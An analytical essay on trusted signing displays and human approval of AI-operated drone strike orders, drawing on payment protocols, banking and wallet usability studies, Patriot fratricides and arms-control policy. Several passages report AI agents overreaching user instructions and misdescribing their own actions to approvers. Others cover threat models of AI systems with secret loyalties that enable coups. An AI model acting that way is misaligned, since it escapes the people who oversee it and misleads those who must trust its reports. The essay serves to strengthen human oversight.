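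In AP2, the trusted surface, the screen where the user gives approval, must not use a language model to communicate or process anything. Sellers and payment companies may use language models elsewhere, but they must check the constraints in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. An approval for the agent to act while the user is absent must name the agent's key, so that another agent can't use it, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

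When a shopping agent exceeds its constraints, the merchant, a separate company with its own computers, can refuse to hand over the goods. A drone force has no equivalent, because the drones already carry the munitions. The AI and the component that enforces its limits may also come from the same supplier and share a circuit board. A ministry could add a similar independent check by having the munition's maker design the arming circuit to stay locked until it has verified the order.

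Ganesan's authenticator comes closer to what drones need, because it checks each action that requires a signature before the action happens. The user signs a mandate that lists the services the agent may contact, the actions it may take, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. For a routine action, the authenticator compares the request with the mandate and signs. For a risky one, such as publishing software, it sends a summary of the action to the user's phone, and her approval is valid only for that action. It keeps a signed record of every action it allows or refuses. In a military version, the drones might observe freely under the mandate but request approval for each strike while they had radio contact.

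Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation. The threat model also leaves out attackers who have administrator rights on the user's machine, physical attacks on the secure hardware, and people who knowingly approve harmful actions, all of which a defence ministry would have to consider. The authenticator shows the mandate in plain language on the computer or a phone, but the user signs it with a passkey, the kind of key people use to log in without a password. The passkey hardware receives only the mandate's hash, so she has to trust the computer or phone to show her what she is actually signing.

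### Adding up several orders

Suppose the official approves the 40-drone order at 15:00, and her staff ask for the same again at 17:00 and 19:00. Each screen accurately shows "up to 12 strikes", but the three orders together allow 36. A commander who wanted 36 strikes and expected her to refuse could split the request into three. An intruder could do the same, and it might also happen by accident if three planners worked separately.

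The device therefore needs to show a running total. For a new order with cap $c$, the most munitions that the force could release that day is

$$T = u + r + c,$$

where $u$ is the number already used and $r$ is the number that earlier orders still allow. If the first order expired after five strikes and the second is still in force with none used, then $T = 5 + 0 + 12 + 12 = 29$. The device could show "Up to 12 strikes, up to 29 today". It would need signed reports from the drones to know about the five strikes. If a report is missing, the device should assume that the drones used the whole cap, which gives 36.

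The count has to cover the whole force, because if three officials each approved one order, each official's device would show a total of only 12. AP2 has a rule against the same problem in shopping: an agent may not present further approved constraints until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Otherwise it could make several purchases with one approval. But this rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker. In a military system, the enforcing components should keep the count and refuse strikes above a daily ceiling, whatever the individual orders allow.

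Delegation can also let a force exceed a total limit. Under Ganesan's design, an agent may pass part of its task to another agent, but the new mandate must be a subset of the old one in services, actions and expiry. This prevents an agent from granting powers it doesn't have, but it would not be enough to limit munitions. A drone team with a cap of 12 could give two smaller teams a cap of 12 each without breaking the subset rule, and together they could release 24. The delegated caps must add up to no more than the original cap.

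### Advance control directives

A few lines on a screen leave out most of what an official would want to settle before letting drones choose targets. Devitt proposes recording such decisions in an "advance control directive", which people would prepare before a mission in which they can't intervene. Her proposal is meant for machines that act too fast for a person to follow, machines that do almost nothing for weeks, and swarms too large to watch.

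The model is the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s and lets patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt admits that these directives have a poor record. They have been of some use, for instance to dementia patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they often aren't linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. Since war is at least as unpredictable as illness, she warns militaries to take these problems seriously.

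She replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions, and that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement or deviate from the actions the agreement authorises. For machines run by AI, that holds only if a component prevents deviations. If a document merely instructs the AI, the AI can still misread the instructions.

Devitt's list of contents has nine items, starting with the machine's capabilities, the conditions in which it can operate and the missions that the directive authorises. The rest are legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and records for later review. A component could enforce some of this, such as a ban on flying in winds above a certain speed, but not the commander's values. Writing those values down might still help the team choose better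 limits.

Before anyone signs, experts would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast machines and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision. The commander who prepares and signs the directive would need detailed knowledge of the machines, while senior leaders would need a summary of the main decision points and limits. That division fits a signing device fairly well. The official could study the directive beforehand, and the order could include its digest, as with a stored plan. But if she is one of Devitt's senior leaders and reads only the summary, someone has to make sure it includes every limit that changes what the drones may do.

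Detailed instructions can also do harm. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Tight limits on drones could likewise keep them from attacking a target that their commanders would have wanted them to attack. The official can reduce this risk by letting the force request a new order, but this works only while the force has radio contact.

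### Permissions that lapse

An order can also become unsafe while the drones are carrying it out. Burak Oktenli's Modern War Institute essay on permission states describes a flying munition that loses its radio link and satellite navigation and correctly stops short of attacking. Then a single clean position update arrives. If the software reverses its earlier step, the weapon regains full permission because of one reading, which an enemy may have arranged.

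His rule is to withdraw a permission immediately when the evidence for it fails, and restore it only after the evidence has been good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. A restored permission should also depend on the specific evidence used to restore it. If the target track, navigation data or version of the AI model changes before the strike, the permission lapses and the drone must establish it again. This goes further than a digest, which fixes only the text of the order.

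The rule works well with a trusted display because the drones' permissions at any time $t$ can shrink but never exceed what the official signed:

$$A_t \subseteq A(o).$$

Her screen remains a true upper limit throughout the mission. The area shows how the shrinking might work. Suppose jamming leaves a drone unsure of its position by up to $e$ kilometres. To be certain of staying inside the boundary, it has to keep that far from every edge, which leaves

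$$(6 - 2e)(4 - 2e) \text{ km}^2.$$

If the drone's position error is half a kilometre, 15 of the 24 square kilometres remain. If the error is two kilometres, none remain and the drone is no longer allowed to strike. If the error then falls, under Oktenli's rule it would have to stay low for a while before the area expanded again.

An enemy who understood this would jam constantly to protect its vehicles. Oktenli answers that giving drones full permission on bad evidence doesn't defeat jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to decide in advance what a drone may still do, such as observe, relay messages or return to a set place. That is a sound answer for most missions, but jamming can still do harm. If the evidence must stay good for 30 seconds before a strike, a brief burst every 29 seconds could keep the drones from ever striking. Oktenli accepts that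 the waiting time should vary, since a system defending troops against a mass attack can't wait as long as one hunting vehicles near civilians.

The waiting time and the behaviour after a failure both affect $A(o)$, so the official has to see them. Two orders might be identical except that one makes the drones hold fire when navigation fails and the other lets them continue using their last known position. For the first order, the device could add the line "If navigation fails: no strikes, return to base".

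### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) already requires some of this. A weapon must complete its attacks within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

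Showing "Drones choose which vehicles" on a signing device would help meet the requirement about who does what. But the directive doesn't require anyone to sign the limits, and it measures the weapon's behaviour against intentions, which a machine can't read. It calls for protection against tampering but doesn't specify a trusted display or a component separate from the AI to enforce the limits.

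The official's screen can't show which vehicles the drones will attack, and the directive's glossary classifies weapons by whether an operator has made that choice. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets, or even one model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. An order to attack "armed vehicles" in a valley therefore makes the 40 drones an autonomous weapon system. Three senior officials would have to approve such a system before formal development and again before its use in the field, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the requirement because of an urgent military need. If the official instead ordered an attack on one column of six vehicles that an operator had selected, the drones could count as semi-autonomous for that mission,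 and her device could show her the column.

These senior approvals cover a type of weapon rather than each mission. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review, but an order to send approved drones into a different valley does not. A signed order would add a person's approval of the particular place, time and number of munitions.

In June the president ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of the update, and Vincent's account of the Pentagon memo of 30 November doesn't mention one. NSPM-11 also requires annual reviews, which according to CSIS put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Until an update appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to what the Pentagon requires.

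NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An official can't do either while jamming cuts her off from the drones, so her only control then is the limits she signed and the component that enforces them.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a mission, such records could show whether the drones used no more than 12 munitions and why they chose each vehicle. The bill would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and a ministry could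 use it to learn how often its enforcing components blocked a strike.

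## How well approvers check a truthful screen

Even when a device shows every limit correctly, the official still has to compare what she reads with what she meant to approve. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) describes a payment system that relies on this step. The user starts a payment on one device and confirms it on a second. A formal proof shows that an attacker who takes over either device can't change the payment, assuming the user compares the details. If she doesn't, an attacker who controls the first device can alter the payment, and she will confirm it on the second.

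### Altered account numbers

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether bank customers make this comparison. The researchers set up a simulated bank. When a customer entered a transfer on her computer, the bank texted the details and a code to her phone. She was meant to check the details before copying the code into the bank's website. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number, as malware on the computer might, and the text message truthfully showed the altered number.

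Participants still confirmed 21% of the transfers in which much of the account number had changed, and 61% of those in which only one of the eight digits had changed. Sources differ slightly on how many digits changed in the easier case. The university's press release, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), gives five or more, while *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) gives half, which would be four.

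Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, give the number of participants in that experiment as 92. They also note that a thief would need luck or cunning to obtain an account whose number differs from the intended one by a single digit. Someone altering a military target would need neither, because almost every set of coordinates refers to a real place. The grid reference in the invented tasking order, 4471 8820, also has eight digits, and changing the second from 4 to 5 would move the target one kilometre east.

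Alhanahnah and Chadwick tested whether people notice more altered payments when the device also reads the details aloud. Ten master's students entered five payments from a printed sheet using a simulated device with only a screen, then did the same with one that also spoke. In each round, the bank's server changed one digit in one account number. Seven of the ten students missed the change with the screen alone, and four missed it with speech. Everyone used the speaking device second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

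They repeated the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. This time each participant used only one of the devices, and the number of altered digits varied. Of 2,249 submissions, 413 were usable. Only 12% of participants caught the alteration with the screen alone, compared with 33% with speech. Many were probably rushing to get paid, and the researchers couldn't separate those who never looked from those who looked and missed the change. The figures are a poor estimate of how well careful people check, though an official with a long queue of orders might also stop looking.

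*Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019) used a more realistic test, asking 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices with the confirmation method they used at their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and also showed the false number on the computer's confirmation page. Most customers did not verify their payments at all. Many checked against the details on the computer instead of the original invoice, so the numbers they compared matched. Customers with a technical background were less likely to fall for the attack.

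An official could make the same mistake by comparing her signing device with the planning system's summary instead of the commander's own statement.

### Explanations of wallet signatures

Checking an account number requires attention but little understanding. Cryptocurrency requests also require understanding, because a user can read every field and still not know what she is approving. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people about these requests, most of them experienced wallet users. Of these, 78% said they looked at the amount and 71% at the recipient's address, but few examined the expiry time. When asked what they trusted, 64% named a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on the contract data.

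Another 30 people decided whether to sign simulated requests. Twelve would have signed a permission to spend unlimited amounts of their tokens, and 13 would have signed a limited one, so the missing limit made almost no difference. A military official might likewise overlook a missing cap on munitions if the rest of the order looked familiar.

Qin and Duan then built a screen that explained each request in a plain sentence and marked its risk in green, yellow or red. They compared it with a copy of the ordinary screen from the popular wallet MetaMask. Each participant saw six requests on one of the two screens. Average accuracy was 67.9% with the ordinary screen and 84.2% with the new one. The share who signed an unlimited permission fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and the share who signed a fraudulent request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%.

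With the new screen, the share of people who approved a harmless login rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so the screen didn't simply make people refuse more often. But the share who approved a medium-risk currency swap fell from 73.1% to 51.0%. People using the ordinary screen were also overconfident. On average, they rated their confidence about the unlimited permission at 4 out of 5, although more than a third of them signed it.

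The colours may account for much of the improvement, since participants mentioned them more than anything else. The paper reports 128 participants, 64 in each group, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of the statistical tests match that smaller total. It also gives two figures for the time the new screen adds to each request, one of almost seven seconds and one of less than a second. Given these inconsistencies, the direction of the main result seems more trustworthy than its exact size.

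A smaller experiment in *TxSum* (2025) had a result in the same direction. Ten people judged five malicious and five harmless transactions from the raw data, and ten others judged them with plain explanations as well. The group with explanations rejected significantly more of the malicious transactions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected harmless ones, but a test with so few people could have missed a moderate increase.

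One of Qin and Duan's participants worried that a wrong explanation would be worse than none. A red or green label on a military order would carry the same risk, since officials would probably look at the colour first.

### Requests from AI agents

An official who approves drone orders prepared by planning software is in much the same position as someone who approves a civilian AI agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each from such an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that the request alone didn't reveal. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it has already filled with the full invoices.

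Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

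A signing device that shows only the exact order is closest to the second row. To do better, the official also needs the original request and the relevant history. After adjustment, the last screen's advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 19.7-point advantage to a 3.8-point disadvantage. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

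These volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, because half of what they saw was unsafe. An official might approve genuine orders for a year before a false one arrived, and by then she could easily have stopped expecting one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those that overreached.

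Another group in the same experiment first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Setting rules first reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group let through 20.1 percentage points more of the unrequested actions. Fewer interruptions didn't make these people more careful, though the two procedures also differed in other ways. Some participants may have approved unrequested actions because they liked them, not because they overlooked them.

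*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports tests with simulated approvers rather than people. Replacing the agent's own account of an action with text generated from the action cut the approval rate for misdescribed actions from 0.54 to 0.03.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Military operators have confirmed or failed to stop a machine's mistakes in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operated Patriot, a system that uses radar and computers to identify incoming threats and guide missiles against them. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later examined how people and software worked together. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, of which nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two shot down friendly aircraft.

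The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. These were two of 11 engagements, or 18%, but that figure doesn't measure how often crews missed wrong classifications, because it leaves out any false alarm that a crew caught in time.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave little time to think. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

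The board also blamed equipment. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and weak communications left some batteries isolated. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

Hawley traces the crews' trust to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but these warnings were not included in training. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley uses the term automation bias for unwarranted reliance on a machine, but he warns against blaming the operators too much, since in a sense they did what they had been trained to do.

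A trusted display would have accurately shown the wrong classification, and the crew would have needed other evidence to reject it.

When Patriot runs automatically with a human override, it can fire if the operator does nothing, whereas an order sent to a signing device is not carried out until an official signs it. Hawley, in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017), distinguishes Patriot's semi-automatic mode from its automatic one, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* relays the manufacturer's description of automated operation with a human override. Requiring a signature loses its advantage if the official approves everything. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated.

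### Approval rates for AI-suggested targets

Armed forces that use AI to suggest targets could publish how many of the suggestions officers approve, but the figure would reveal little about how well the officers check. Let $w$ be the share of suggestions that are wrong and $m$ the share of those that an officer misses. If the officer approves every correct suggestion, the approval rate is

$$a = (1 - w) + wm.$$

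Suppose 5% of the suggestions are wrong. An officer who approves everything without looking has an approval rate of 100%. One who catches four of every five errors and approves everything else has a rate of 96%. The second officer is far better at the job, but their approval rates differ by only four percentage points.

The time officers spend on each target is only slightly more informative. An officer may approve in ten seconds after a colleague has spent a day on the evidence, or when nobody has looked at it. To measure how well officers check, researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong. In real operations, people may still dispute this long after a strike. They may also dispute what part AI played in choosing the target, as officials still do in the case of the school in Minab.

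### The time budget

Reading takes time even when the screen is perfect. At an assumed five seconds an entry, an official would need

$$257 \times 5 = 1{,}285 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 21 minutes, to read the 257 entries that the faulty Ledger app had shown as one. If orders arrive at a rate of 30 an hour, she has two minutes for each, and ten more would arrive while she read that list.

The official can read 24 entries in two minutes, but then has no time left to compare them with anything. If the ministry limits an order to 20 targets, reading them takes 100 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds for the area, the times, the weapons and the commander's statement. The six-line screen for the 40-drone mission takes about 30 seconds to read, leaving a minute and a half to think about the mission.

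Spreading the work gives officials more time for each order. If each order needs three signatures and goes to only three of six officials, each official sees 15 orders an hour and has four minutes for each. But orders don't arrive evenly. An official who had to review ten in five minutes would have only 30 seconds for each, even if the rest of the hour was quiet.

More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 to 39 seconds with the two most detailed screens and still approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing an agent's requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the same study, repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust.

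A ministry should therefore send officials orders no faster than they can review them, even if planning software can write them faster. If an official runs out of time, the order should lapse. The device could also refuse an approval until the official has opened every page, although this would prove only that the pages appeared on the screen.

### Fewer fields, visible changes and typed values

The bank experiments are a strong reason not to make people compare long strings of digits. An order should have few fields, and the device should show each in a form that makes an error obvious. For a target, that could be a map, a place name from a protected list and the distance to the nearest friendly unit, with the coordinates below. A one-kilometre shift is easier to notice on a map than in the second digit of a grid reference. The screen must still show every limit that changes what the drones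 may do, so the designers have to simplify the order itself as well as the screen.

Highlighting what has changed since the last order would help with routine missions. The device could show "Same as yesterday's patrol, except weapons ON (yesterday OFF)". The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments tested such a screen, but they show that people are bad at finding small differences, which a computer does easily. For banking, Alzomai and colleagues proposed that a phone photograph the transfer on the computer screen, read the text and compare it with the bank's message. In 60 trials by 12 people, the phone converted 49 photographs into valid text, so the idea worked but needed better cameras or software.

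Highlighting changes could also draw attention away from an old mistake, because a wrong target carried over from yesterday's order wouldn't be highlighted. An attacker could move the boundary of a patrol by 200 metres a day, so that no single change looked important. The device should therefore compare each order with the previous one and with a version that officials have reviewed in full, using records that the host can't edit.

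Requiring the approver to type in a key value is safer in principle, because a careless mistake is more likely to lead to a rejection than to a wrong approval. Kiljan, Vranken and Eekelen, in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, call the idea "What You Enter Is What You Sign". Alhanahnah and Chadwick describe a version used by German banks, in which customers get the code by typing some of the transfer's details into a card reader, much as in EMV-CAP. A customer who presses a confirm button without looking approves a thief's transfer. If the customer instead has to type the account number from the invoice into the reader, the code doesn't match the thief's transfer and the bank rejects it. Although their own speaking device was easier to use, Alhanahnah and Chadwick concluded that the German banks had chosen well.

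For a strike, the official could type the target's coordinates from the commander's written statement, and the device would sign only if they matched the order. The device must not show the coordinates until she has finished, or she could copy them from its screen. She must not take them from the planning system either, for the same reason that Haupert and Gabert's customers should have used the invoice. A typing error will sometimes hold up a genuine order. Typing is also impractical for long lists and protects only the fields she enters, so the best fields to have her type are the target and the number of munitions.

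### What nobody has tested on commanders

The participants in these experiments were bank customers, students, wallet users and volunteers. A defence official has more training and far more at stake, which might make her more careful, but she might be less careful if a superior is waiting for the order, if she trusts her staff or if she has already approved hundreds of orders. The Patriot inquiries show that military training can strengthen misplaced trust, but they don't provide an error rate for someone who reads an order and signs it.

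A ministry could measure that rate in exercises by mixing false orders with genuine ones, all addressed to a training fleet so that a mistaken signature did no harm. The officials would know that it was an exercise but not which orders were false. To resemble real work, the false orders would have to be rare, and this makes the test slow. Suppose one order in 50 is false and officials miss 20% of those. After 100 false orders, the estimate would still be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way:

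$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.08.$$

Officials would have to review 5,000 orders to see 100 false ones. At 15 reviews an hour, testing one version of the screen would take 333 hours of officials' time. Comparing two versions would take at least twice as long, and the ministry would need separate exercises to learn how results changed after months of routine approvals or during a real crisis.

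## Whether a truthful screen makes approval meaningful

Suppose an official did perfectly in such an exercise. Her screen is truthful, she reads every line, and she never signs an order that differs from the one her commander asked for. A sceptic could still argue that her approval means little when AI runs the force:

1. An approval is meaningful only if the approver could tell the order from ones she would refuse.
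2. A trusted display reveals only differences in the signed data.
3. An AI-operated force decides much of what she cares about after she has signed.

If all of this is true, a truthful screen is not enough.

The official who signs the order for 40 drones to attack armed vehicles in a valley might accept a strike on a gun truck in an empty field but refuse one on the same truck beside a crowded bus. Both missions would begin with the same signed order, so no display could show her which strike she was approving. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this as a core problem with autonomous weapons in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They explain that the surroundings trigger the strike, so the user doesn't know or choose the exact target, time or place.

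### Approval as a veto or a record

One objection is that an approval can be useful as a veto even if the approver understands little. During ceasefire talks, for example, the official might refuse every armed mission, and to do that she only needs to see the word "ARMED". How much the screen has to show therefore depends on her grounds for refusing.

This makes the sceptic's standard easier to meet, but a veto still has to meet it. An official who can't pick out the orders she would refuse can only block everything, block nothing or guess.

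Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether approving or vetoing a machine's proposal is enough engagement in a decision to use force. They do say that a person who is morally responsible for such a decision must answer to others for it, be able to give reasons, and let others contest them. An official who blocks armed missions during ceasefire talks can do this. One who approves an attack because the software is usually right can explain why they trust the software, but can hardly give a reason for that particular attack.

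An approval can also serve as a useful record. Even if the official understood nothing, her signature would help investigators establish which order the drones received and whose key approved it. The sceptic is still right that the signature wouldn't give her any control over what the drones do.

### Forecasts and training

The device could also show an order's simulated results. Planning software might run the mission 1,000 times in simulation and report that the drones hit a civilian vehicle in 60 of the runs. Two orders with identical limits would then look different on the screen if one sent the drones to a valley with more traffic.

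But a forecast doesn't limit what the drones may do. If it predicts no civilian hits and the drones then hit six cars, they may still have kept within every signed limit. Signing the forecast would prove which one the official saw, but wouldn't make it accurate. Even after 1,000 simulated runs without a civilian hit, the true rate in the simulated valley could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real valley may also differ from the simulated one in ways the programmers didn't foresee.

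Planners can sometimes turn a forecast's assumption into a limit in the order. If the forecast assumes at most 20 civilian vehicles on the road, the order can require the drones to stop attacking when their cameras detect more than 20. A component separate from the AI could enforce this limit if the count were reliable.

The official may also know things that no display shows. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition campaigning for a treaty, describes users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. An official who has watched these drones mistake tractors for armoured cars will learn more from the same six lines than a newcomer. She knows from training how the force tends to behave, but she can't know what it will meet that afternoon.

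### The comparison with human subordinates

Commanders of human troops also sign orders that leave much open. A general who orders a brigade to take a town doesn't choose which houses each platoon will enter. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, bases a definition of human control on this fact. Miller points out that the law of war requires a commander to control the operation as a whole, for instance through rules of engagement, time limits and protected areas, but not every pull of the trigger. A sceptic who accepts this standard for soldiers has to explain why it isn't enough for drones.

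The best answer is that soldiers use their own judgment when they carry out an order. A captain who has trained with his commander knows that "clear the road" doesn't mean shelling the ambulance on it. He must refuse a plainly unlawful order, and a court can punish him for what he does. He can also hold his fire out of mercy when the law would let him shoot. Boulanin and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon removes this discretion, because it applies force whenever its sensor data match a target profile. Even a drone programmed to recognise a white flag couldn't adapt to a situation its designers hadn't considered.

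Soldiers panic, take revenge and sometimes obey criminal orders. In Miller's example of a weapon that hunts tanks, tests might show that it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks much less often than people do. A commander could then choose the weapon to meet her duty to protect civilians, but she would lose the captain who could tell her that the order itself was wrong. Mistakes might also spread further, because forty drones with the same software may well misjudge the same kind of tractor in the same way, which forty human crews are unlikely to do.

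Legal responsibility also weakens. Miller accepts that a commander isn't liable if she uses a tested weapon for its intended purpose, sets reasonable limits, and the AI then does something completely unforeseeable. Miller compares this to a fault in a guided bomb and argues that it can happen only once, because a second occurrence would be foreseeable. That seems too optimistic for software that changes often, since each new version of the AI could fail in a new way. Miller does require that investigators be able to find out why the AI acted as it did. If they can't, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

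### Orders whose every outcome is acceptable

The sceptical argument loses much of its force when an order leaves the machines little room. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this. Since the commander can't know which strike will occur, she has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. If $A(o)$ is again the set of courses of action that order $o$ allows, and $L$ is the set of lawful ones, the condition is

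$$A(o) \subseteq L.$$

An official can apply the same test to what she herself would accept. If she would accept every action an order permits, she doesn't need to know which one the force will choose. An order to shoot down incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea for one hour might pass this test.

The valley order does not. In the earlier invented example, about a third of the vehicles that the software flagged were civilian. If the drones chose among them at random, cutting the cap from 12 strikes to one would still leave a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Closing the road would help more. Miller suggests roadblocks for this purpose. If only 20 civilian vehicles remained in the valley and the software still wrongly flagged 1% of such vehicles, the chance that it would flag at least one of them, assuming independent errors, would be

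$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

Many officials would still refuse that. They might accept it if the planners also limited the targets to tanks, which are easier to recognise than "armed vehicles".

The screen matters because the official can't judge what an order permits if she sees the wrong limits. The sceptic has shown that a truthful screen isn't enough for broad orders, but it can support a meaningful decision when the order is narrow and its limits are enforced.

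### AI built to follow the law

Designers could also try to give the machines some of the captain's judgment by training their AI to refuse unlawful orders. This would help most with orders that are obviously illegal, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd outside parliament.

A truthful screen would help less with ordinary targeting decisions. Proportionality is especially hard to judge, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Experts at a workshop that Boulanin and colleagues organised in 2019 disagreed about whether machines could ever make such judgments. Some thought better technology might overcome the difficulty. Others held that the law requires a person to make the judgment, however capable the machine becomes.

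An AI also needs the right facts before it can refuse. If it had relied on the target database in the Minab case, it would have found a military facility listed where the school stood. An enemy might also exploit its caution by painting red crosses on tanks. A court can't punish an AI that makes the wrong choice.

Whoever controls the software also controls which orders it refuses. A minister who wanted to use a brigade against parliament would have to win over many soldiers, but someone with access to the drones' updates could replace a law-abiding AI overnight. A ministry should therefore require a separate type of order and more signatures to change the AI model, as it should for changing the approvers' keys.

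Training of this kind would narrow the gap between drones and soldiers, mostly for the worst orders. It wouldn't remove the sceptic's difficulty, because the official can't see how the AI will interpret the law in a situation that hasn't yet occurred.

### Why officials still need the screen

A force that obeys valid signatures will obey whoever decides what the officials' devices sign. Without a trusted display, that can be the person who controls the host. He could show the officials an order for a flood-relief flight while their devices signed an order to surround the parliament. The drones would check the signatures and take off, whereas in a human brigade many people would handle the order, and some officer would probably telephone the ministry.

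He would still need the officials to approve something, and they might notice when the relief flight didn't appear. But he would only have to succeed once if the false order also replaced the drones' stored keys.

People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Developers might give AI systems secret loyalties that tests don't detect. A few insiders might gain exclusive access to powerful AI for planning, weapons development or cyberattacks.

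How much a trusted display would help depends on who is trying to seize power. It would help most against an intruder or a planner with no authority of his own. He would have to persuade three of six officials to approve an order whose text openly told the drones to surround the parliament.

Requiring three of six officials to sign would be a weaker defence against a head of government, who might appoint all six. Four of them would have to refuse to block an order, and finding three willing signers is much easier than winning over a brigade of several thousand soldiers. The ministry could raise the threshold for any operation on home soil, or have parliament and the courts appoint some of the approvers.

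A display would not stop drones with a secret loyalty if their AI could ignore the signatures. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for such loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Separate locks on the weapons would also help.

Officials need some view of the order that the host can't change, whatever form it takes. They could meet in a room, read the order on paper and type it into a computer that has never been connected to a network, but that computer's screen would then serve as a trusted display. Telephone calls are a useful extra check, but AI can imitate voices, and there may be nobody in the force to take the call.

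### False confidence and blame

Critics could reply that a secure screen might do more harm than good. A minister who hears that officials approve every order on tamper-proof devices may let drones hunt for targets in places where he would otherwise have insisted on live supervision. Boulanin and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons put distance between a decision and its consequences, in time, in space and in the user's understanding. This can create a "moral buffer", in which people pass responsibility to the machine. Pressing "approve" on an impressive device could make officials feel in control even as that distance grew.

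This is a good reason not to let a signature replace supervision. It is a weaker reason to do without the trusted display, because a ministry without one might well use digital signatures anyway, and the minister could then be just as confident with less justification.

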